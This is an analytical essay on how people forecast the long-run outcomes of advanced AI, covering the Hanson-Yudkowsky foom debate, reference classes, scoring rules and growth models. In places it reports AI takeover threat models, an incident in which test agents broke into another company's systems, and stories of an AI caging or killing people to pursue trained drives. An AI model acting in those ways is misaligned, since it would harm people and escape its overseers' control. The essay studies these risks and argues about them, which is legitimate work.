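# How to argue about the long-run outcomes of advanced AI: analogies, scenarios and confidence in predictions

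## The dispute and why outcomes cannot yet settle it

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Economists, computer scientists, philosophers and, more recently, governments have tried to work out where it leads, and their forecasts range from fast but manageable growth to human extinction. They also disagree about method, and often one person sees no evidence in an argument that another considers strong evidence.

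In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. On 18 November, Hanson summarized their positions in a post that is now a chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI (one that programmers write, rather than a copy of a scanned human brain) would go without warning from almost no power to overwhelming power. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10%.

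The second number was only Hanson's estimate of Yudkowsky's view. When readers asked, Yudkowsky gave a higher one, over 70% for the coming century, and Hanson replied that his own was still under 1%. But by then Hanson was forecasting a different event, anything before 2108 that would make it matter whether an AI was "friendly", roughly whether its goals suited human beings. The two had not agreed on one description of the event.

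By Hanson's account, he and his opponent agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its risks would be almost unprecedented, and that long-run historical trends were only weak evidence about it. So he attributed their disagreement to the abstractions each relied on and how far each trusted his own analysis, rather than to some fact about computers that one of them had missed.

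An abstraction, in Hanson's sense, keeps a few features of a thing and drops the rest. Weight and volume are enough to work out how hard it is to carry a hammer in a tool kit, but explaining why nobody should hold it up in a thunderstorm requires knowing that it is long and conducts electricity. Hanson took his abstractions from the study of economic growth, where many researchers had tried them on many cases. He complained that Yudkowsky had worked out his own abstractions, which had not been tested in this way. Yudkowsky answered that the choice of abstraction already contains most of the conclusion. He told Hanson that to use one word for the rise of human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

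In 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that forecasts of doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that extends from animals through people to machines of unlimited knowledge. Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that his argument requires nothing more. A new test result would not obviously change either man's mind, because Pinker was disputing the concept of intelligence behind the forecasts, while Alexander was extrapolating from a series of models.

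### What the forecasts are about

These debates mix three questions. The first is when advanced AI will arrive. The second is how fast it will then change the world, and in particular how soon it will lead to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. The third is whether people will keep control.

The answers affect one another. People have time to notice and correct mistakes if the change takes decades, but mostly not if it takes weeks or hours, as Yudkowsky had in mind. But the answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others, as the later history of the 2008 debate shows. Hanson had expected copies of human brains to come before hand-coded AI, but machine learning then advanced much faster than brain scanning. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up the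 case for gradual change, revisiting some of Hanson's arguments in 2018. Christiano has since helped to run AI safety work for the US government, but he is not optimistic about controlling AI. In lectures that appear in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip".

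He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that no person could stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process, and he says human self-determination would be over even if nobody did. Many writers would therefore count a takeover as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction is narrower than takeover, so one person's probability of extinction can differ from another's probability of takeover without the two people disagreeing.

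### The vocabulary of forecasting

Forecasters distinguish an inside view from an outside view. Taking the inside view means predicting a case from its own details and the causes at work in it; taking the outside view means predicting it from how similar past cases turned out. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* illustrates the pair with a team that has to design an academic curriculum and wants to know how long the job will take. The team can study the curriculum and the people who will write it, or it can ask how long earlier teams needed. (People also use the two terms for other contrasts, such as one's own reasoning against the opinions of others, and some would rather drop them altogether.)

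The earlier teams make up a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to learn from. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class, so if four out of ten teams gave up before finishing, the base rate of giving up is 40%. The figure depends on which teams the forecaster includes. If the forecaster leaves out teams that had never written a curriculum before, it may drop to 20%.

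A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. A commuter who is fairly sure that her train will be on time might have a credence of 0.9. One morning is not enough to judge whether that number is right. Over a year, however, we can check her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she says 90% on two hundred mornings and the train is on time on about 180 of them, she is well calibrated at that level.

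A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The most common, the Brier score, takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result, so 0 is the best score and 1 is the worst. Suppose a weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on Monday, 30% on Tuesday and 60% on Wednesday, and it rains only on Monday.

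| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.8 | rain (1) | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Tuesday | 0.3 | dry (0) | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Wednesday | 0.6 | dry (0) | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Her average is 0.49 divided by 3, or about 0.16. Someone who said 50% every day would have scored 0.25.

The rule squares the error so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their real credence. Suppose a forecaster's real credence in rain is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.9, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. The logarithmic score, the other common rule, has the same property but punishes confident mistakes much more, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to what actually happened approaches zero.

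### Why nobody can score the main forecast yet

Weather forecasters can check their calibration because they get a result every day. Hanson and Yudkowsky cannot do this for the jump in AI capability they argued about, because it would be a single event and has not happened. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking many questions that resolve soon, but it is unclear how far skill at those questions carries over to a question about a century.

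We would also learn less from waiting than one might expect. If we take the two figures in Hanson's post as exactly 1% and 10%, and the period they cover passes with no sudden jump, Hanson's Brier score is 0.0001 and Yudkowsky's is 0.01. Both are excellent, and the difference between them is smaller than the weather forecaster's score on her best day. Hanson would have given 99% to what happened and Yudkowsky 90%, so an observer who had trusted them equally at the start should end up at about 52 to 48 in Hanson's favour. If Yudkowsky's figure were 70% instead of 10%, the same outcome would move the observer to about 77 to 23, but it would still take a century.

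If the jump happened, it would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view, favoring it ten to one on the first pair of figures, but in the worst case nobody would survive to use that evidence.

Forecasters who cannot wait for an outcome normally use a base rate, but here people disagree about the reference class. Hanson counted earlier speed-ups in growth as relevantly similar. Yudkowsky thought only the dawn of life was comparable in scale to a self-improving AI, and did not think even that comparison supported an extrapolation. Eighteen years later, Christiano and Wiblin report much the same situation. Christiano told his audience that he knows of no quantitative model or reference class that gives a probability of takeover, and that any number expresses "someone's subjective opinion", which applies to his own coin-flip estimate too.

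Some of the claims the two men made in passing can now be checked. A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, graded only claims on which strong evidence had arrived in the fifteen or so years since the debate began. They include whether Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, was a promising route to AI, and whether one AI project's improvements would be of much use to another. The review judged each man's view by how surprised someone who held it would have been by what followed. Some of this evidence bears on the main question, because it is harder for one project to race ahead alone if improvements spread easily between projects. Such evidence can make a sudden jump more or less plausible, but it does not directly test whether one will occur.

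Recent incidents don't settle the dispute either. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks the agents followed almost the same course that a takeover attempt would, except that they did not come to see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Someone who doubts his forecast can accept all of this and reply that the two missing elements are the ones that matter. The disagreement is again about reference classes, in this case whether the incident is a small precedent for a takeover or a different kind of event.

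### What people are doing in the meantime

Governments and companies are acting before the question is settled. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee review the results. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that day that the risks were "very real" and that how to address them was still under discussion. Within a week, Trump had chosen his director of national intelligence to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI*, 2026). By 3 December, the accord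 had deadlines of the end of that month for hiring auditors and the end of January 2027 for minimum internal standards (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

Others want much more. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published by Common Dreams, quotes Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, who called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. It also cites an estimate by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that AI has a 10–20% chance of wiping out humanity. The choice between audits and a ban depends on how one expects failures to unfold. Audits make sense if failures will become apparent in time for someone to act on the report, but a ban makes more sense to a person who thinks the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover.

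### Five ways to argue without an outcome

People who have to reach a view now must decide what else to count as evidence, and five answers recur.

Hanson forecasts the outcomes of advanced AI by looking for earlier changes that resemble it in the respects that matter, and he expects roughly the result that usually followed them. This method is attractive because other people have already applied the same abstractions to other problems and seen where they fail.

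Yudkowsky reasons from causes because he thinks past cases stop being a guide when the forces driving events change. He says this method can reach only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support is heavily on one side, though the conclusions can be drastic.

Some critics trust only tested theories, and want to know what observation would count against a prediction of doom before they give it any weight. The company Mechanize takes this position in an essay, and complains at the start that its opponents have no standard argument for it to answer. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* reproduces the essay with a critic's annotations.

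Another group would not assign the risk a probability for policy purposes, because a government should have stronger grounds for restricting people than a probability estimate with no agreed base rate or tested model behind it. People who hold this view can still think the danger is real. Christiano accepts much of its premise, though he still gives a figure.

Finally, some forecasters write out a scenario year by year so that readers can see and challenge their assumptions. One example is *AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*. The reviewer in *FP! Week In Review #41* accepts that superintelligence could come soon but objects to the scenario's economics, in which real GDP grows by 50% in 2032.

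## Forecasting from past cases

People usually expect their own work to go better than it does. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes two experiments that showed this. In one, researchers asked some people to plan their Christmas shopping in detail (where, when and how) and asked others only when they expected to finish. The detailed planners expected to finish more than a week before Christmas on average, and the others four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In the other experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When the researchers asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline.

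The students already knew the fact that would have given them an accurate forecast, but they did not use it. Psychologists call this mistake the planning fallacy. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo concluded in 1993 that if people apply both methods with equal skill, the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate. Zach Freitas-Groff quotes them in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* and adds an observation by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who study forecasting, that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

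Hanson applied the lesson to advanced AI in June 2008, in *Outside View of Singularity*. He used "singularity" to mean a sudden change to much faster growth. He complained that nearly everyone who wrote about the next one imagined in detail how it might happen, and forgot how quickly errors accumulate in that kind of reasoning. He also expected people to explain why this case was an exception, as investors had during the dot-com boom.

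Hanson preferred economists' concepts to Yudkowsky's untested ones because, by his account in Hanson and Yudkowsky, thousands of researchers had worked with the economists' concepts for decades. Past cases can also count against a theory of causes. Yudkowsky held that growth speeds up most when a new kind of process takes over the work of finding improvements, as human brains took over from natural selection. He ranked inventions that improve how people think, such as writing and science, second. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson said that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar factors, although Yudkowsky's ranking implied that the arrival of humans should have raised them by much more. He also did not think writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. Hanson acknowledged that historians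 still dispute the causes of these changes, so his comparison with history is some evidence against Yudkowsky's theory but not a refutation.

### Hanson's growth forecast

Hanson's own forecast starts from how long the main thing that was growing in each period took to double. For the human periods, he used the world's total output, which economists estimate from population for most of history because people lived near subsistence. For the time before humans, he used the size of the largest animal brains. The last two columns below show how much faster growth was in each period than in the one before, and what the same speed-up would do to an economy that now doubles every 15 years.

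| Period | Doubling time | Speed-up | Next doubling time, from 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 148 times | 5.3 weeks |
| Farmers | 860 years | 267 times | 2.9 weeks |
| Industry | 15 years | 57 times | 13.7 weeks |

Simple division therefore gives about 3 to 14 weeks. But Hanson's 2008 post gives "a week to a month", and Yudkowsky reports Hanson's figure as one to two weeks. The estimates seem to differ because Hanson did not always start from 15 years.

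The doubling times in the table come from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. One model, a sum of exponential curves, fits well only with an extra stage between farming and industry, during which output doubles every 58 years. Hanson found this stage hard to interpret. It seemed to be needed only because the change to industry was more gradual than a simple sum allows.

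He preferred a model that can make each change gradual or abrupt. If x is the output of the old kind of economy and y the output of the new kind, their combined output is

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

When a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. When a is very large, the result is close to the larger of x and y, so the economy switches abruptly as y overtakes x. When a is close to zero, the change takes a very long time. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. In this model, the world is still partway through the Industrial Revolution, and the doubling time will eventually fall from 15 years to 6.3.

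Hanson's model starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing that by the model's past speed-ups of roughly 150, 250 and 145 times gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. This is probably where "one to two weeks" comes from.

The longer range appears again in Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. He says growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times, so that an economy now doubling in about 15 years would double in a week to a month. Those factors give 3 to 13 weeks from a 15-year doubling time, but 1.3 to 5.5 weeks from 6.3 years. The second range is close to his, so he may have kept the 6.3-year starting point from his earlier paper. If so, his figures are inconsistent, because the factor of 60 comes from dividing a 900-year doubling time for farming by 15 years for industry. If industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, that speed-up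 was about 145 times, and the upper end of the forecast falls from a month to little more than two weeks.

The differences between these figures would matter little to someone deciding whether to worry, because an economy that doubles in three months would be as strange as one that doubles in two weeks. The choice of model matters more. If the 58-year stage counts as a separate period, the record contains two smaller speed-ups, and Hanson's simpler model gives a next doubling time of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which is extraordinary but leaves time for elections and new laws. The historical data barely distinguish between the two models, which have the same number of adjustable parameters and average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%.

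The 6.3-year starting point is also open to some doubt. It implies growth of nearly 12% a year once the change to industry is complete, but Hanson's own 2008 article described growth between 1950 and 2003 as relatively steady, with little sign of acceleration. The article treated 15 years as the doubling time the economy was settling into.

The date of the next change is even harder to estimate. According to the same article, output doubled nine times in the hunting period, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, which would make the next change overdue. Brain size doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and if industry also lasts for 16 doublings, the change should come by about 2075. A commenter on *Phase Transitions and AGI* objects that we can learn very little about the time between transitions from so few of them. Another commenter, who had built a statistical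 model of long-run growth, wrote under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might give no more insight than a verbal debate.

Hanson did not claim much certainty either. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series stopped, Hanson put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between 1/4 and 1/2. He called this "one or two bits of surprise", which is as surprising as a coin landing heads once, or twice in a row.

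His growth estimate applies to whatever innovation comes next, which may not be AI. To connect the estimate to AI, he argued that wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so only something able to replace or greatly improve human labour could speed up the whole economy that much. This is a causal argument, which the list of doubling times does not support.

### Whether one project could pull ahead

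Even a perfect forecast of growth would not have settled the 2008 debate, because output could double every few weeks either through one AI that had left everyone else behind or through millions of firms growing together.

On this question Hanson relied on a different pattern. He thought that the people who started each new period had gained a smaller advantage over everyone else than those who started the period before. Britain began the Industrial Revolution, for instance, but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. He suggested that information now spreads more easily, and that people who depend on one another's trade are less likely to displace one another. He therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next change, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

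Hanson also described a team that had tried something like self-improvement. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart saw very early what computers would be good for and ran a skilled team for years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that building a powerful tool takes a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

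Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI. In his view, how quickly a project's output feeds back into its own ability helps explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. If he is right, Engelbart's failure shows what happens when that feedback is weak, so we learn little from it about a system with strong feedback.

### Reference class tennis

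Yudkowsky complained more broadly that anyone can find a reference class to suit a conclusion, and he called the resulting exchange "reference class tennis". One blogger, writing as taw, classed the singularity with other beliefs that a new world is coming, none of which had supposedly come true, and so expected nothing to happen. Hanson classed it with the rise of farming and industry and expected the whole economy to speed up. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design. Those cases suggest that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too conservative.

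The outcome would not show that any forecaster had used a good method, because people would decide which class of past cases was the right one only once they knew what had happened. They would say that AI had resembled farming if growth sped up everywhere, or the origin of life if one AI took over.

Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for students. He reasoned that a student's past assignments are like one another, the new one is like them too, and the same causes are probably at work each time. He compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many balls from the same barrel. When a new case differs from past cases no more than they differ from one another, he thinks a forecaster can reasonably rely on the past result alone. Otherwise, he would rather reason from causes.

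His earlier dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*, makes a similar point. After watching many people sleep, you can be fairly sure how long the next person will sleep, but you should be less sure how long a cat will. Another character asks what will stop every software manager from claiming that his project is as different from other projects as a cat is from a human, and is told that such managers are fools. They may be, but an outsider still has to tell the fools from the managers whose projects really are different, and Hanson's warning about excuses addressed that problem.

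Yudkowsky's test is also harder to apply to Hanson's series than it looks, because the past cases have very different causes. Evolution enlarged animal brains, hunters spread across continents, and Europeans built factories. AI is arguably no further from factories than factories are from brain evolution, so it could be said to pass the test. But passing means little when the past cases are so unlike a barrel of similar balls. The cases look more alike if we compare only the speed-ups, which all lie between 57 and 267 times. We can't use that similarity to decide whether AI belongs with them, since whether AI will produce a speed-up of that size is what we are trying to predict.

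Hanson would say this is why the purpose of a comparison matters. In the chapter "Abstraction, Not Analogy", he also compares his hammer with a mask that has a similar texture and colour balance. The comparison is superficial if you want to know how hard the hammer is to carry, but it is the right one if you want to hang the hammer on a wall. He therefore rejected Yudkowsky's contrast between surface analogies and deep causes, and asked which abstractions had proved useful for the question at hand. Yudkowsky was describing a sudden rise in the growth of a system's overall capability, and Hanson thought growth economics was the natural place to look for abstractions that fit that case.

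In his reply, *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can choose the relevant features without some view about causes. We might predict that Socrates will die from hemlock because other people who drank it died, or because we know it stops nerves from working muscles, even if we had never seen anyone drink it. A forecaster who groups AI with farming and industry has already judged which causes matter, and Yudkowsky wanted that judgment stated so that others could dispute it.

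I think Yudkowsky wins this point, but it costs Hanson less than it may seem to.

In *Foom Debate, Again*, which Hanson had published by 2013, he denied believing in one true analogy and called past transitions a "useful if weak data-driven prior", meaning a starting estimate to adjust as other evidence comes in. He wrote that dozens of factors had affected growth over the last few million years, but growth had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times. He thought an AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, unlikely to cause such a jump unless the study of growth gave some special reason to expect one. We can use past cases in this way to judge how strong a causal argument for a jump has to be, and Yudkowsky can still try to supply one.

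In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Hanson also denied that he was trying to close the discussion. He said he had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had, and had offered much more than one projection. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to end debate, but maintained that he had done so in the June 2008 post. That post suggests that people take inside views partly to show off what they know, but it ends by recommending "a wary open mind". Another commenter pointed out that Hanson could expect a certain kind of argument to be weak and still be willing to hear it.

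In a later post, *The Great Cycle Rule*, he gives almost the same doubling times. He says that nobody can be very sure of such patterns, but that "we surely should not ignore them".

### Trying several classes at once

Freitas-Groff's response to the disagreement was to collect many reference classes and see how far their answers differ. He wanted starting estimates of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. These are some of his results for a fifty-year period:

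| Reference class | Lowest and highest figure | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species driven extinct by a newly intelligent species | 0 to 67% | 6.69% |
| Known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 to 0.104% | 0.07% |
| Products with a serious defect | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% |

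These figures do not all measure the same thing. The last class, for example, includes recalls of cars and meat, so someone has to decide what kind of recall corresponds to a catastrophe.

Forecasts based on earlier inventions depend heavily on how the forecaster counts them. No invention has caused human extinction, so the raw base rate is zero, but a short run of survivals doesn't prove there is no risk. Freitas-Groff uses a standard correction that starts as if we had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After n harmless inventions, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). Seven harmless inventions give about 6%, and eighty give about 0.6%. A forecaster can change the answer tenfold by grouping inventions such as nuclear weapons and engineered germs into a few broad categories or counting many separately. Freitas-Groff warns that the choice of inventions is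 subjective and that the result depends heavily on the starting assumption.

His estimates of the probability of extinction range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the classes, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. He also estimates that 5% to 60% of the resources people now control would pass to AI, with averages of about 16% to 26%. By these estimates, AI is much more likely to end up controlling a large part of the world than to kill everyone. He puts the probability of existential catastrophe somewhere between the two ranges.

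He finds the complaint about reference class tennis "informative but not all that damning". Some classes are more plausible than others, and the exercise at least shows which classes someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. The more weight we give to what humans did to other animals, the more worried we should be. He suggests treating the numbers as the start of a discussion and adjusting them for arguments about AI itself.

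This is a reasonable use of the method, but the highest estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest. Anyone who dismisses the risk as too small to consider would have to explain why nearly all of these classes are misleading. To conclude that extinction is more likely than not, someone would need strong arguments that most of these classes don't provide. Between those positions, the result depends mostly on Freitas-Groff's weights, which he chose partly by intuition, and he calls the work rough and non-academic. People who believe that advanced AI has no suitable reference class would also reject the average.

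### One name for many methods

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, once recommended the outside view enthusiastically, but came to think that the term did more harm than good. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class. He found people using it for extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or feeling that an idea was too weird to be true. By his rough impression, only about a fifth of the uses he met involved a reference class. One well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

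Kokotajlo's main worry was that people were giving these other methods credit for experiments that had tested something else. The students' essays show that past finishing times are a good guide to the next one, but not that lowering a forecast because it sounds like science fiction makes it more accurate. He was happy to keep all the methods, but wanted people to stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they meant.

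One defender of the term "outside view" replied that people usually make clear which method they are using, and that it is easy to ask if they don't. He thought the problem was the word "the", which implies that each question has only one outside view, and he was content with "an outside view". He also believed that most intellectuals still pay too little attention to past cases, and feared that people would replace bad outside views with worse inside views.

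Yudkowsky doubted that a new name would help, because people would call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting". He proposed his test as a rule for naming the method, which would be called analogy if the new case was less like the past cases than they were like one another. Another participant answered that this is a matter of degree. Even someone who forecasts next year from her own past has to decide whether to count the last ten years, her adult life or her whole life.

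## Reasoning from causes to an end state

In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky sorted forecasting problems by the information available to the forecaster. If every part of a system behaves in a precisely predictable way, an engineer can calculate a result that nobody has seen before, such as the path of the first rocket to the moon. If a problem is one of many with similar causes, as the students' essays were, past results give a better forecast than imagining the details. He thought advanced AI fits neither description, because it would be new and would change the forces that have driven events so far.

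The remaining option was to reason from causes. He trusted this only for rough conclusions, and only when the evidence strongly favored one side. He called this approach the weak inside view, and the engineer's method the strong inside view.

Yudkowsky had been working this way before he tried to justify it. He was surprised when Hanson proposed checking his theory against past growth curves, because it had never occurred to him that his view should produce numbers. Years earlier he had extrapolated a date at which computers would match the human brain, but he gave that up when he realised that the hardware needed would depend on the program. He admitted that his three-way division was "to some extent an argument produced after the conclusion".

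Hanson repeatedly asked what distinguished "deep" reasoning from "surface" reasoning. Yudkowsky answered that one warning sign of surface reasoning is extending a pattern past a change in the causes that produced it, without describing those causes. A trend can break even without such a change, as when house prices rose for years and then fell. But a forecaster who knows that the causes are about to change has a specific reason to doubt that the trend will continue.

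### Moore's law when machines do the engineering

Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2008 he was unwilling to bet against extending the trend to 2015, when human engineers would still be doing the work. But he objected to extending it sixty years, past the arrival of superintelligence, as he thought the futurist Ray Kurzweil had done. The pace of Moore's law presumably depends on how fast engineers think, and all the data come from human engineers. He argued that progress ought to speed up if minds that ran a million times faster took over the work.

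Yudkowsky's argument supports the claim that a doubling would take less time, but it doesn't establish how much less. Suppose a doubling takes 24 months, and engineers spend 90% of that time thinking and the rest waiting for factories and tests. If they thought a million times faster, the thinking would take about a minute and the doubling would take 2.4 months. If thinking took up only half of the time to begin with, the doubling would take 12 months. The argument gives us no way to choose between these figures.

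The faster pace might not last, either. Some readers of his post pointed out that engineers already use each generation of computers to design the next, and need more help from them each time just to keep the doubling time steady. Suppose each doubling takes twice as much engineering as the last. A team of fixed size that thought a million times faster, and never had to wait for a factory, would complete the next twenty doublings in about two years instead of forty. By then each doubling would take about a million times as much work, so the team would be back to one every two years. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this, saying that computing power might shoot up to the limits of physics and then stop for good.

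So the argument about Moore's law supports the conclusion that progress should be faster, at least for a while, if machines do the engineering. We can't infer from it how fast progress would be or when such machines will exist. It also doesn't support Yudkowsky's larger claims that hand-coded AI would probably arrive within a few decades and that a single machine would suddenly be able to take over the world. Hanson replied that it was time for Yudkowsky to present the analysis behind those claims.

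The method also has little track record. Yudkowsky could not think of a past case that showed how causal reasoning of this kind does when it conflicts with a plain extrapolation. He thought nobody could have predicted the first self-copying molecule by extrapolating from a lifeless universe, but he doubted that he would have done much better by watching the molecule itself. Even if he had understood that it could copy itself, he might have expected it to fill its tidal pool and stop, and so missed almost everything that followed.

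### Predicting the end without the path

A forecaster who cannot give a rate or a date may still know where events will end up. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rely on this idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which separates "hard calls" about details from "easy calls" about outcomes. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their main illustrations. We can be very confident that you won't win the lottery, though nobody can say which numbers you will choose or which will come up. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, even though nobody can trace each of its molecules. Adler's *Review* adds the example of the chess program Stockfish, which will beat you even though you can't foresee its moves.

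*Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says that the outcome is often more predictable than the pathway "because many paths lead to the same destination". Yudkowsky and Soares therefore do not present the disaster story in the middle of their book as a prediction. They say that each choice they made in writing it may be plausible, but that a few such choices are enough to make one particular path very unlikely.

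In many systems, the end state is easier to predict than the path to it. Climate scientists can say more about the average temperature in 2100 than about the weather on a given day two months from now. In each of these cases, though, we know why different paths lead to the same outcome. A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose because a draw of six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, all equally likely. Ice melts in warm water because heat flows from the water into the ice, and physicists have tested the laws that describe this many times.

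With chess, part of our confidence comes from past games. Players' ratings are calculated from their results, and if one player is rated d points above another, the usual formula for the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An 800-point Elo lead gives an expected score of about 99%, and Stockfish's lead over most people is larger than that. So the chess example, which seems closest to superintelligence, rests partly on a base rate, the kind of evidence Yudkowsky thinks is missing for AI.

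Without a known reason for convergence, uncertainty about the path usually means uncertainty about the end. We cannot foresee the next hundred years of a country's politics, so we cannot confidently predict its constitution in 2126. One critic of the end-state argument accepted a version from chemistry, where the final products of a reaction are easier to predict than the short-lived substances in between. He had seen no comparable reason to think that the world would settle into one particular state after advanced AI, or that everyone would be dead in that state. He also pointed out that the rules of chess guarantee two sides with opposed aims and a clear definition of winning. Someone who applies the chess example to AI has to argue separately that AI systems would have goals that conflict with human survival, that they would act together, and that "winning" would mean killing people rather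 than just owning more than people do.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider it an easy call that someone will eventually build superintelligence. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, they say it is relatively easy to notice that the laws of physics allow something and to predict that someone will eventually do it. This may well be right about superintelligence, but the prediction has no deadline, so it is of little use to someone deciding what to do this decade.

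### The case for near-certainty

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. "We do not mean that as hyperbole," Yudkowsky and Soares write. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes them as believing that AI research will inevitably produce such machines. That overstates their view, since they want an international treaty to prevent it. Their thesis is conditional, so it could be true without anyone dying if nobody builds superintelligence this way.

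Yudkowsky and Soares begin their explanation of why the paths converge with training. Developers reward an AI for succeeding at tasks, and they argue that a machine that reliably succeeds will act as if it wants things. They use "wants" loosely, as a review in Lawfare explains: the chess engine Stockfish "wants" to win in the sense that it defends its pieces and sets traps. But they argue that developers cannot choose what the AI will want.

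Rob Bensinger is a colleague of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets out their reasoning without the book's comparison to human evolution. It argues that training produces a mixture of drives that happen to balance at the behaviour the developers reward. When an AI misbehaves, its developers suppress the symptom because they understand little about the cause. As the AI becomes more capable, it gains options that its training never covered. The same drives then lead to outcomes nobody intended, and by then the AI is too powerful to stop.

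Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) summarises a series of stories that Yudkowsky and Soares tell about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep its users chatting. The stories are meant to show that the details of what an AI wants hardly affect the outcome. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and makes them chat with delight all day. In the next, it prefers artificial partners, so it kills everyone and talks to those. In another, it prefers strings of nonsense to conversation. Mink wants something different in each story, but free and happy people are never the best way to get it.

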